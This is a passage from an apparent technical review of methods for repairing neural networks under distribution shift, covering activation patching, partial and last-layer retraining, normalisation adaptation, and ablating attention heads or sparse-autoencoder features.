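The main experiment used hourly electricity consumption for 321 customers. Van Sprang and colleagues delayed the timestamps by up to 23 hours but left the consumption figures unchanged. They then used activation patching, replacing the activations in the model's hour part with those from a run on the true timestamps. The linear and free parts kept their activations from the run on the delayed timestamps.

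In the feed-forward version, this lowered the error at every shift and brought it close to the error on the original data. In the attention version, it made forecasts worse when the shift was small.

The feed-forward result is good evidence that training encoded the hour of day where the designers intended. Other parts of the network also resembled the hour, and in the 2026 version one part of the next encoder layer had a CKA of 0.86 with it. But replacing the activations in the bottleneck was enough, presumably because the next layer gets its information about the hour from there.

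The experiment was in one respect easier than repairing a real clock fault, because by van Sprang and colleagues' description only the timestamps of the past data were wrong. Autoformer's decoder receives the timestamps of the hours it has to forecast as a separate input. A faulty clock would probably corrupt those too, and a repair in the encoder would not correct them.

### Resemblance is not control

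In the 2024 paper, the hour part of the attention version had a centered kernel alignment (CKA) of 0.99 with the hour of day, compared with 0.77 for the feed-forward version, but intervening on it worked less well. Van Sprang and colleagues suggest that changing one head inside an attention block has more unforeseen consequences than changing a slice of a linear layer's output.

A part can also have a CKA score of 0.99 with the hour of day while carrying another signal. Suppose the two signals are uncorrelated and sit in separate activations. If the other signal accounts for 12% of the part's variance, CKA with the hour is still 0.99. At 45%, it is about 0.77. Overwriting a part that scores 0.99 can therefore replace a good deal besides the hour.

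The contrast between the two versions weakened in 2026, when van Sprang and colleagues reported a CKA of 0.99 for the feed-forward version's hour part as well, although its forecasting errors were the same as in 2024. They say the intervention helped the feed-forward version but no longer discuss the harm to the attention version. The attention result still shows that a near-perfect CKA does not guarantee a useful target, but the earlier figures do not show that a lower CKA makes a better one.

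In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence from other forecasters. They tested nine pretrained models on artificial series with known properties, such as the slope of a trend or the frequency of a cycle. In 42 of 63 combinations of model and property, a linear readout could recover the property from the model's activations almost as well as a reference method that was given the process behind the series. But when they changed the property in the input, the forecast in the median case moved only 46% as far in the right direction as the reference forecast did. In three models, changing the trend's slope moved the forecast the wrong way.

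Yang and colleagues could produce the right forecasts by changing the activations directly. These changes usually pointed in a different direction from those caused by a new input, so a method that looks for where the information is stored could miss the directions that control the output. A few shared directions summarised the effective changes, but a few directions often did about as well when Yang and colleagues shuffled the targets. Finding a compact set of directions is therefore weak evidence of having found the mechanism.

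Yıldırım looked for superposition in an ordinary forecasting transformer using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that are each active only some of the time. If there were much superposition, extracting more features should reproduce the network's forecasts better. Increasing the number of features from 0.5 to 4 times the number of dimensions changed the forecast error by only 0.2% on average. The apparent lack of superposition removes one obstacle to a clean edit, at least in the block Yıldırım examined. But multiplying the ten most active features by five moved the forecasts by only about 0.03, on a scale where the data have a standard deviation of 1. An engineer may therefore find well-separated features in a forecaster and still be unable to correct much by changing them.

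### From an intervention to an edit

The shifted-clock experiment changed no weights. It took the correct activations from a second run with the true timestamps, and anyone who has those timestamps can correct the input instead, as with the clock-rotation edit. Each model took about 30 minutes to train on one graphics card, so retraining would not have been difficult either.

The relation between true time and demand also stayed the same. A lockdown changes that relation, so no run with correct timestamps could supply the missing activations. Somebody would have to work out what the hour part should now contain, or learn it from new data.

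The hour part may not carry the whole daily pattern. When van Sprang and colleagues decoded each part separately, the hour part produced a daily cycle, but the free part seemed to supply finer detail, including a low second peak. An edit confined to the hour part could therefore move the main cycle without moving the second peak. Van Sprang and colleagues also acknowledge that designers have to choose the concepts before training, so an hour part doesn't help if the change is in how demand responds to frost.

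The same network would allow a much closer test of the proposal. An engineer could take data from before and after a real change in habits, train only the weights that produce or read the hour part on a few days of the new data, and compare the result with full fine-tuning and a matched random control. Van Sprang and colleagues report no such experiment.

### Adapting a concept bottleneck without labels

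Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, tested real shifts and changed weights permanently. Their method, CONDA, adapts image classifiers when the new pictures have no labels. A large pretrained network, which they leave frozen, turns each picture x into features φ(x). The bottleneck computes concept scores Cφ(x), where each row of C is the direction of one concept, and a final layer with weights W and biases b turns these scores into a class. CONDA has three steps, each for a different kind of failure:

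1. Blur or noise can distort the concept scores even though the picture shows the same thing. CONDA adjusts C until the scores for each class are distributed much as they were in the source data.
2. Familiar concepts can appear in new combinations, such as a waterbird photographed on land. CONDA retrains W and b.
3. The list may lack a concept that the new pictures require. CONDA adds new concept directions, with weights of their own.

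The training labels are predictions from two other classifiers built on the same frozen network. The zero-shot classifier was not trained on the task, and the linear probe is a single layer trained on the source data. CONDA uses the prediction with the higher confidence. Choi and colleagues tested CONDA on three kinds of bottleneck. The table shows average accuracy on the target data before and after adaptation, in percent.

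| Target data | Better of the two guessing classifiers | Concepts from a general library | Concepts learned from the data | Concepts proposed by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 84.1 | 82.6 → 84.4 | 89.8 → 85.1 | 81.2 → 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 55.3 | 51.5 → 53.9 | 72.3 → 70.8 | 52.2 → 54.8 |
| Waterbirds, changed backgrounds | 61.1 | 32.0 → 60.7 | 45.0 → 61.1 | 46.2 → 62.7 |
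| Metashift, changed backgrounds | 94.7 | 84.5 → 93.7 | 90.5 → 93.8 | 83.7 → 93.9 |
| Camelyon17, tissue images from other hospitals | 93.7 | 89.7 → 91.2 | 95.0 → 92.5 | 91.8 → 93.2 |

Accuracy rose in 12 of the 15 cases, by almost 29 points in the best one. In all 12, the unadapted bottleneck was less accurate than the better of the two classifiers that supplied the labels. In the three cases where accuracy fell, the unadapted bottleneck was already more accurate than both classifiers. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from copying two classifiers that have no readable concepts. On Waterbirds, the zero-shot classifier was about as accurate without any adaptation as the adapted bottlenecks.

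Choi and colleagues also applied the steps separately, and those results are more useful for the proposal. On corrupted images, adjusting only the concept directions worked better than all three steps together. When the backgrounds changed, retraining only the final layer did as well as the full method or better. The right part to change depended on the kind of shift, and changing more than necessary could reduce accuracy. However, they compared the named parts only with one another, not with random parameters.

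### Routing what each example can change

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, sets the location during training. In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. With gradient routing, the engineer chooses which weights each example can adjust and stops its gradients from reaching the rest. If all the examples on one topic can adjust only one block of the network, knowledge of that topic should collect there, and deleting the block should remove most of that knowledge.

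Cloud and colleagues used the method mainly to isolate and remove capabilities. Deleting a block changes the weights, but is a different task from restoring accuracy after a shift. The method would also be hard to apply to the electricity forecaster. Every training example has an hour, so no subset of the data isolates the hour-of-day pattern. An engineer could route weekday mornings to a separate block, but would have to guess years in advance that mornings would change.

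### Memory slots

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced one feed-forward block of a language model, in layer 12 of 22, with a memory component that records which of its parameters each text uses. The memory has a million slots, each with a key and a value, which are both lists of trainable numbers. For every token (a word or piece of a word), each of four memory heads finds the 32 slots whose keys match best and combines their values. An engineer can see which slots a new fact involves by counting how often each slot is selected.

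Counting alone is not enough, because some slots help with grammar or other general work. Lin and colleagues therefore borrowed a score that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score of slot i = (slot i's share of all accesses in the new batch) × ln((B + 1)/(nᵢ + 1))

Here B = 1,000 is the number of background batches, which are sampled from ordinary training text, and nᵢ is the number of those batches that use slot i. Suppose one slot receives 0.4% of the accesses in a new batch and appears in 9 background batches. Its score is 0.004 × ln(1001/10), or about 0.018. A slot that receives 1% of the accesses but appears in 999 background batches scores only about 0.00001. Training changes only the values of the highest-scoring slots.

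In the main test, Lin and colleagues taught a model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. With sparse memory fine-tuning, which changed 500 slots at a time, the model learned the facts at least as well as with full fine-tuning or LoRA. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions that were not part of the training, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning. In a second test, the model learned from 1,824 passages of Wikipedia, and sparse memory fine-tuning changed 10,000 slots at a time. The other two methods could match it on the new material, but the model forgot more with them.

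Some of that advantage comes from the training algorithm. Lin and colleagues used the optimiser that suited each method best, which was plain gradient descent for sparse memory fine-tuning and AdamW, a more elaborate algorithm, for the other two. When all three used AdamW, sparse memory fine-tuning still caused less forgetting than the other two, but more than it did with plain gradient descent.

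Lin and colleagues also came close to running a matched control. They trained the same number of slots but chose them by raw usage, without the background comparison. The model learned about as much but forgot more, and the gap widened when they trained only 50 slots, so the choice of slots mattered. Raw usage is a weak control, though, because it favours the general-purpose slots that do the most damage when they change. A better control would draw slots at random from those the batch uses. Drawing from the whole memory would not be fair, since a batch never touches most slots and training on it could not change them.

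*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes adding memory layers to models that have already been trained. The extended models learned new facts quickly with little forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning produced little learning and badly damaged performance on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning.

Lin and colleagues changed weights, but they did not test a distribution shift. Their model only had to learn additional facts, whereas under concept shift it would have to replace outdated answers. Those answers might also be stored in the ordinary weights of the other 21 layers, which sparse memory fine-tuning does not change.

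## Experiments that retrain only part of a network on shifted data

Few networks are built with a designated place for edits, such as an hour part or a memory layer. An engineer can still divide an ordinary network into consecutive blocks of layers, train only one block on the new data and check whether accuracy returns. This tests whether changing a small part of the network is enough, and the engineer doesn't first need to know what that part does.

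### One block at a time

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) started this line of work with *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. They took image classifiers trained on a large source data set and trained them further on a small set of labelled target images, freezing every block but one. They repeated this for each block and compared the results with fine-tuning the whole network. The target sets included 1,000 images for a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of pictures in ten classes, and 400 for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The table gives percent accuracy on other target images.

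| Shift | Best part to train | Untouched | All weights | Best part only | Gradient-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with noise, blur and other corruption | First block | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet with similar corruption | First block | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | 51.2 |
| Living-17: same animal classes, new kinds of animal | Middle block | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30: same classes, new kinds of object | Middle block | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
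| CIFAR-10 with the ten labels in reverse order | Last layer | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | 87.7 |
| Waterbirds with balanced backgrounds | Last layer | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | 88.0 |
| CelebA with balanced sex and hair colour | Last layer | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | 82.2 |

The unmodified models' scores on Waterbirds and CelebA are lower than random guessing between two classes would give, so they are presumably for the group of images on which each model is least accurate.

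The best part of the network to train depends on where the shift occurs. Corruption alters the pixels, which the first layers process, while reversed labels change only how visual features map to answers. Lee and colleagues connect this to the independence of causal mechanisms, since a change in one mechanism should require changing one region of the network.

In every row of the table, training only the best part of the network beat training all the weights, although on Living-17 the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The largest gain, 7.9 points, was on the reversed labels. An engineer who knows the rule can also correct that shift exactly, without training, by reversing the order of the last layer's ten rows of weights.

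Lee and colleagues tested a vision transformer on two shifts that came from real data collection. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, the untouched model was right 86.2% of the time at a new hospital. Training all the weights on 100 labelled images raised this to 92.3%, and training only the embedding layer, which first converts the image into activations, raised it to 95.6%. On FMoW, a set of satellite images, the untouched model was right 35.5% of the time. With one labelled image for each of 62 types of building or land use, training all the weights raised this to 38.9%, and training only the last three blocks raised it to 44.9%. Accuracy reached only 87.5% on Camelyon17 when the last three blocks alone were trained, and only 36.0% on FMoW when the embedding layer alone was trained.

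These figures understate how many labels are needed. On Camelyon17, for example, choosing the training settings took another 100 labelled images. Lee and colleagues also tested only on target data, so the results do not show how much source accuracy each choice preserved.

In another experiment, the researchers created a fault by adding random noise to the weights of one block. When the noise was in the first block, training that block brought accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for training the whole network and 33.7% for training only the last layer. But when the noise was in the last layer, training the block before it gave 92.0%, and training the last layer gave 91.8%. One part of a network can therefore compensate for a fault in another, so restoring accuracy by retraining one part does not prove that the fault was in that part.

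### Why training every weight can do harm

Lee and colleagues also prove that training only the first layer can beat training everything when target data are scarce. Their network has two layers and is linear. The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix B, and the second multiplies the result by a row of weights v, so the prediction is vBx. The argument goes as follows:

1. The source inputs vary only in certain directions, and the trained network predicts all of them perfectly. Half the target inputs are like the source inputs. The other half lie in new directions, at right angles to the old ones. The true relation between x and y is the same everywhere.
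2. The target examples are numerous enough to cover the new directions but too few to cover all the old ones.
3. Gradient descent changes B only in the directions of the inputs it trains on. If no example covers some old direction, Bx keeps its value there, whichever layers are training.
4. With v frozen, the prediction in that direction stays correct. Training B also corrects the new directions, so the error on the target distribution falls to zero.
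5. If v trains too, fitting the new directions changes it, except by a coincidence of probability zero. The network then multiplies an old Bx by a new v, and the prediction in the uncovered direction is wrong.

In an invented example, a network with one hidden unit forecasts electricity demand from the amounts of heating, lighting and electric-car charging. The source data contained no electric cars. Each unit of heating or lighting should add 12 megawatts to the forecast, and each unit of charging should add 15. The target data come from summer, so they include lighting and charging but no heating.

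| Layers trained | v | B | Effect of heating | Effect of lighting | Effect of charging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | (6, 6, 0) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| First | 2 | (6, 6, 7.5) | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Both | 3 | (6, 4, 5) | 18 | 12 | 15 |

The last row follows from a known property of such networks. When gradient descent takes very small steps, v² minus the sum of the squares in B stays constant, here at −68. Both kinds of training fit the summer data perfectly, but the network with two trained layers will overestimate heating by half in winter.

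The theorem shows that such shifts exist and that full fine-tuning leaves some error, which could be small. It also assumes that the relation between x and y stays the same, so it does not apply to the lockdown.

Two simpler results explain why it matters which layer is retrained. If the target inputs are an invertible distortion of the source inputs, x → Ax, replacing the first layer B with BA⁻¹ undoes the distortion exactly. If every output is multiplied by a constant, multiplying the last layer v by the same constant is enough. If the network sets negative activations to zero between the layers, as most do, training only the other layer may be unable to solve either problem.

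### When the advantage shrinks

Lee and colleagues found that on corrupted images, training only the first block worked at least as well as training the whole network, even with one target image per class. The gap narrowed as they added images, which fits the theorem because more examples cover more directions.

The results also depend on the training algorithm. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiments on the two real shifts, using AdamW instead of plain gradient descent for both source training and adaptation.

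| Weights trained with AdamW | Camelyon17 | FMoW | FMoW, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| All | 96.4 | 29.2 | 52.9 |
| Embedding layer | 96.9 | 41.8 | 50.1 |
| Last three blocks | 96.6 | 46.1 | 52.4 |

On Camelyon17, the model trained with AdamW was more accurate before any adaptation than the best adapted model trained with plain gradient descent. Better source training therefore improved accuracy more than choosing the right layer did. On FMoW, full fine-tuning damaged the smaller model but was slightly ahead in the larger one.

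The largest gap between training all the weights and training only some came from adaptation without labels. Lee and colleagues used a method called MEMO, which makes altered copies of a test image and trains the network until its average prediction over the copies is confident. On corrupted ImageNet images, the unadapted network was 46.5% accurate. When the network kept its updates from one image to the next, accuracy fell to 1.8% with all weights trainable and rose to 49.0% with only the first block trainable. But resetting the weights after every image gave 47.8% with all weights trainable, only 1.2 points below the first-block result, so freezing most of the network mainly prevented damage from accumulating.

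Finding the best part by trial takes one training run per block, and labelled data to compare them. Lee and colleagues therefore tried to choose from the gradients. For each set of weights θ with gradient g, they computed

relative gradient norm = ‖g‖/‖θ‖

They scaled the results to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplied each set's learning rate by its score, so that weights with relatively large gradients changed most. This method (last column of the first table) did at least as well as full fine-tuning on all seven shifts. It usually did worse than training only the best part, chosen by trial, and was 6 points behind on reversed labels. A second criterion, based on how consistent the gradients were, reached only 17.3% on reversed labels. Gradients give some information about where to train, but they don't reliably identify the best place.

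### Updating the normalisation layers

In some cases, the design of the network already tells an engineer what certain numbers do. A batch-normalisation layer stores the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each of its inputs, as measured on the source data. It transforms an activation z into

γ × (z − μ)/σ + β

where γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns in training. Suppose an activation has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the source data, and a certain object produces the value 3. The normalised value is 1. If a faulty camera halves every activation, the same object produces 1.5, which the old statistics turn into −0.5. The new mean is 1 and the new standard deviation 0.5, and using them gives 1 again.

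Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, re-estimated μ and σ from unlabelled corrupted images without changing any trained weights. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, rose from 39.2% to 50.7% on corrupted ImageNet images. It reached 48.6% with batches of only eight images, because they blended the new statistics with the old. The new statistics made up n/(N + n) of the blend, where n is the number of new images and a larger N gives more weight to the source data. With N = 16 and n = 8, the new statistics count for a third.

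The gain from re-estimation depended on the network's original training. For one network trained only on ImageNet, re-estimation lowered a standard corruption-error score from 66.6 to 56.7. For the same design first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the score barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and for a larger version it rose from 45.7 to 47.3.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, went one step further and also trained γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. With no labels to learn from, they minimised the entropy of the predictions:

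H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the predicted probability of class c. Entropy is low when one class receives nearly all the probability, so training makes the network more confident. On corrupted ImageNet images, Tent had an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for re-estimating the statistics alone. When Wang and colleagues trained all the weights the same way, the network never outperformed the unadapted network.

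A larger shift could require changing more of the network. When the data shifted from computer-rendered objects to real photographs, Tent reduced the error from 56.1% to 45.6%, while training everything except the final classifier reduced it to 39.6%. A network can also be confident in wrong predictions. When the data shifted from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, Tent increased the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

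*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes normalisation-based methods as needing little compute but reliable only if the sampled statistics are representative and the incoming data are stable enough. They also depend on a visible change in the inputs. The forecaster's inputs stay the same, so re-estimating the statistics would return the values already stored.

### Retraining the last layer

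The last layer of a classifier also has a clear role, weighing the features that earlier layers extract. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether a network that relies on a misleading cue has also learned the right features. In Waterbirds, the network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. An ordinary network scored about 74% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it scored 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The ordinary network could therefore recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

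They therefore discarded the last layer and trained a new one on held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| CelebA: hair colour, where sex is the misleading cue | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| MultiNLI: sentence pairs, where words such as "never" mislead | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
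| CivilComments: toxic comments, where mentions of identity mislead | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

The averages weight each group by its share of the source data, so they show how much accuracy the repair loses if those proportions stay the same. The background helps identify the bird when the two usually match, and the retrained layer makes less use of it.

Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues found this limit with artificial images that paired a simple digit with a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, a new last layer could not reliably tell the vehicles apart. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried last-layer retraining on medical images and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing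 group but leaves the model susceptible to misleading cues. The last layer may also be a poor choice to retrain after a large shift. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that the best layer for reading out an answer moves earlier as the new data become less like the pretraining data.

Balancing the data seems to matter more than choosing which layer to retrain. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) investigated why last-layer retraining had seemed to work even with unbalanced held-out data. It found no improvement when the held-out data had the same mix of groups as the training data, and large improvements when the mix was more even. With the amount of data and the mix held equal, the worst-group accuracy of last-layer retraining had a correlation above 0.9 with that of ordinary training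 of the whole network on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

Kirichenko and colleagues cite earlier results that fit this account. Training a whole network on a balanced subset gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, only about three or four points below last-layer retraining. Last-layer retraining is still effective and takes little compute, but its success is weak evidence that the fault was confined to the last layer.

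### Choosing layers in newer models

In robotics, the best part of a model to train also depends on the type of shift. Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, studied five models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They trained each region of a model separately and measured how much its weights changed relative to their original size. The largest changes were in the vision encoder for shifts in appearance, in the language part for reworded instructions, and in both the vision encoder and the part that produces actions for new objects. The pattern held in all five models and on two sets of simulated tasks.

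Syed and colleagues then tried to predict those needs from ten unlabelled observations. They compared activations with stored source activations and measured how sensitive each region was. They used the predictions to decide where to place LoRA matrices and how large to make them. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter model after appearance, layout, objects and instructions had all changed at once.

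| What they trained | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.4% |
| All weights | 74.6% |
| 16 million parameters, placed by the prediction | 73.4% |
| 16 million, spread evenly | 62.4% |
| 16 million, all in the region that needed most change | 56.1% |
| 16 million, placed at random | 42.8% |

Spreading the retraining evenly is a stricter comparison than placing it at random, and the predicted placement still beat it by 11 points. Concentrating all the retraining in one region did worse than spreading it evenly, as one would expect when several things have changed.

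On a real robot arm facing reworded instructions, the model succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts when the trainable parameters were placed where the method predicted they were needed, 22 with full fine-tuning, and 7 when roughly the same number of parameters was spread evenly. The method had no clear advantage when an obstacle partly hid the target object, because it predicted that many layers needed training and there was no obvious place to concentrate it.

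The evidence for using gradients to choose layers has become less consistent. *FoCTTA* (2025) selects the layers with the largest gradients under simulated shifts. *Hierarchical Adaptive networks with Task vectors for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) selects the prediction layer with the smallest gradient, on the grounds that it needs the least adaptation. *ZOTTA* (2026) selects layers that group similar images differently on source and target data, and reports better accuracy than with the largest-gradient layers or with all layers. These methods differ in what they train and how, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they show that there is no settled interpretation of what a large gradient indicates about a layer.

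*Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) re-examines a claim from an earlier version of the paper that gradients on misclassified images identify which layers to repair. It tests all 35 ways of choosing three of the network's seven groups of layers. The gradient-based choice came 11th and removed a net 7 of 453 errors, while the best choice removed 18 and the worst added 20. Choices that included the layer with the largest gradient removed 6.2 errors on average, while the others added 1.4, so the gradient ranking carried some information. The data had not shifted and the effects were tiny, so this does not refute the earlier results on shifted images, but it does show that one successful repair is not enough to confirm the diagnosis behind it.

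Choosing layers by testing them directly has worked better. *FORGE* (2026) ranks the layers of small vision models on one set of simulated corruptions and tests the selected layers on others. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, recalibrating the best 8 layers recovered 19.6 points of accuracy, compared with 18.4 for all 21. Changing the less useful layers slightly reduced accuracy, as in the 2022 experiments.

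Studies of language models mostly concern new skills or output preferences, so they are indirect evidence about restoring lost accuracy. *LLaMAX2* (2025) reports that training selected layers of an 8-billion-parameter model on programming data gave accuracy 0.61 to 4 points higher than full fine-tuning, and that full fine-tuning lowered performance on three of four web-programming tests. In *LinguaMap* (2026), training only the last one or two layers worked best for making a model answer in the right language, which fits the older finding that changes in the output are best handled near the end of the network. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) comes closer to using interpretability because it selects layers by path patching, a variant of activation patching.

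Most of the other methods choose layers by the type of shift, by trial or by measures of sensitivity, without working out what the layers compute. That can be enough to restore accuracy. For the forecaster, the pattern suggests training the layers near the output, because the same inputs now require different answers. But the pattern doesn't show whether the frost and Sunday forecasts also depend on those layers.

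## Experiments that remove a misleading cue from a trained model

When a network relies on a cue it should ignore, such as the background in Waterbirds, researchers who can find the components that carry the cue can switch them off, sometimes without any training. This is a more direct use of interpretability than choosing which layers to retrain.

### The shift and worst-group accuracy

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the correct answer that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, a network that relies on the background in the Waterbirds dataset loses accuracy under a sub-population shift in which more birds appear on mismatched backgrounds, even though the birds look the same.

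Each group combines one label with one value of the cue, so Waterbirds has four groups. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Suppose a hypothetical network is right on 98% of the images in each matching group and 40% in each mismatched group. Its average accuracy is 95.1% if 5% of the images are mismatched and 69% if half are, but its worst-group accuracy is 40% in both cases. As long as accuracy within each group stays the same, no change in the groups' proportions can bring the average below 40%.

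Every extra cue multiplies the number of groups. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) gives the example of UrbanCars, a data set in which the background and a nearby object can both be misleading. Two labels and two values for each cue make eight groups, and a classifier has to avoid relying on either cue.

Of the five conditions for a targeted edit, the fourth (that the new values are known or easy to learn) is the easiest to meet here, because an engineer can set the cue's contribution to zero or to its average. This is called ablation. It isn't enough for the electricity forecaster, because the hour of day still matters after people start getting up later. Ablating the hour would remove the evening peak along with the outdated morning rise.

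### Switching off attention heads

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) studies CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers that are similar when the caption fits the image. CLIP can tell waterbirds from landbirds without training for the task. It compares the picture with a caption for each and picks the closer match.

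CLIP's image representation is a sum of contributions from its attention heads, its feed-forward blocks and the input, so researchers can examine each contribution separately. In the middle-sized of three models, replacing the direct contributions of all the feed-forward blocks with their averages lowered accuracy on ImageNet only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Among the attention layers, only the last four had much direct effect. Gandelsman and colleagues interpreted the 64 heads in those layers as follows:

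1. Collect a head's contributions over many images.
2. From 3,498 descriptions written by ChatGPT, pick the one whose direction accounts for most of the variation in those contributions.
3. Remove that direction and repeat, up to 60 times.
4. Read the resulting list and label the head.

One head's list starts with photographs from the Arizona desert, Alberta and Rio de Janeiro, and another's starts with pictures of six subjects and of four people. Gandelsman and colleagues then replaced the direct contribution of each head they had labelled a location head with its average. As a control, they ablated ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in percent.

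| CLIP model | Unchanged | Best of five random ablations | Location heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (ViT-B) | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| Medium (ViT-L) | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 |
| Large (ViT-H) | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 |

Ablating the location heads helped more than ablating random heads in all three models, even though keeping the best of five random trials favours the control. This is good evidence that the labels identified useful targets. But random ablation accounts for more than half of the gain in the small model, and the gain in the large model was only six points.

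The method changes the model's activations, not its weights. Setting a head's output weights to zero would make the change permanent, but it would also stop the head from influencing later layers, an effect that Gandelsman and colleagues did not test.

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, repeated the test and found a smaller gain in the medium model, from 44.5% to 61.8%. They also found that the ablation lowered accuracy in all three models on CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs with unusual backgrounds. The medium model's accuracy fell from 66.1% to 62.5%.

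The paper's own method, Locate-Then-Correct, uses labels instead of a person's interpretation of each head. It splits the mismatched images into those CLIP classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. Heads that contribute more to the wrong answers presumably encode the background, while those that contribute more to the right answers encode the bird. The method ablates the background heads and amplifies the bird heads along directions taken from GPT-4o's descriptions of how the classes differ. The table compares it with JTT, a training method that gives extra weight to examples an earlier classifier got wrong.

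| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in percent | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Location heads ablated, as in Gandelsman and colleagues | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| JTT | 72.3 | 81.6 | 85.7 |
| JTT followed by Locate-Then-Correct | 86.4 | 89.6 | 89.1 |

Applying the same treatment to random heads worked poorly, so the choice of heads mattered. Amplifying the bird heads helped more than removing the misleading cue by ablating the background heads. On CounterAnimal, Locate-Then-Correct improved accuracy by about one point at most.

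Training a classifier for the task usually does better than ablation alone. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 86.5% to 93.5% for methods that train with group labels, and last-layer retraining is in the same range. These classifiers were trained on Waterbirds data, unlike unmodified CLIP. But Locate-Then-Correct added 3 to 14 points when applied after JTT, so locating heads can be useful in addition to training.

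### Sparse autoencoders and SHIFT

An attention head can do several jobs, and ablating it stops all of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate those jobs. It rewrites a list of activations x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction called a feature, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active on this input, b is a constant and ε is what the autoencoder doesn't capture. Training keeps ε small and penalises the sum of the fᵢ, so only a few features are active at a time. If a biography activates a "female" feature with strength 3 and a "hospital" feature with strength 2, ablating the first removes 3v₁ and leaves 2v₂, b and ε.

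Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained such autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with 64 times as many features as activations. The uncaptured part ε was 1–15% of the variance. They used the features in a method called SHIFT:

1. Estimate from gradients how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features with large effects.
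2. Have a person inspect the texts on which each of these features is most active, and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original data with those features still at zero.

Steps 1 to 3 are an activation intervention, and step 4 adds partial tuning.

The test used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels did not show whether the task was to recognise profession or gender. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. They judged 55 of the 67 features in the circuit irrelevant.

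| Method | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender (ideal: 50) | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Ablate the 55 neurons that most affect gender | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Ablate the 55 features that most affect gender | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
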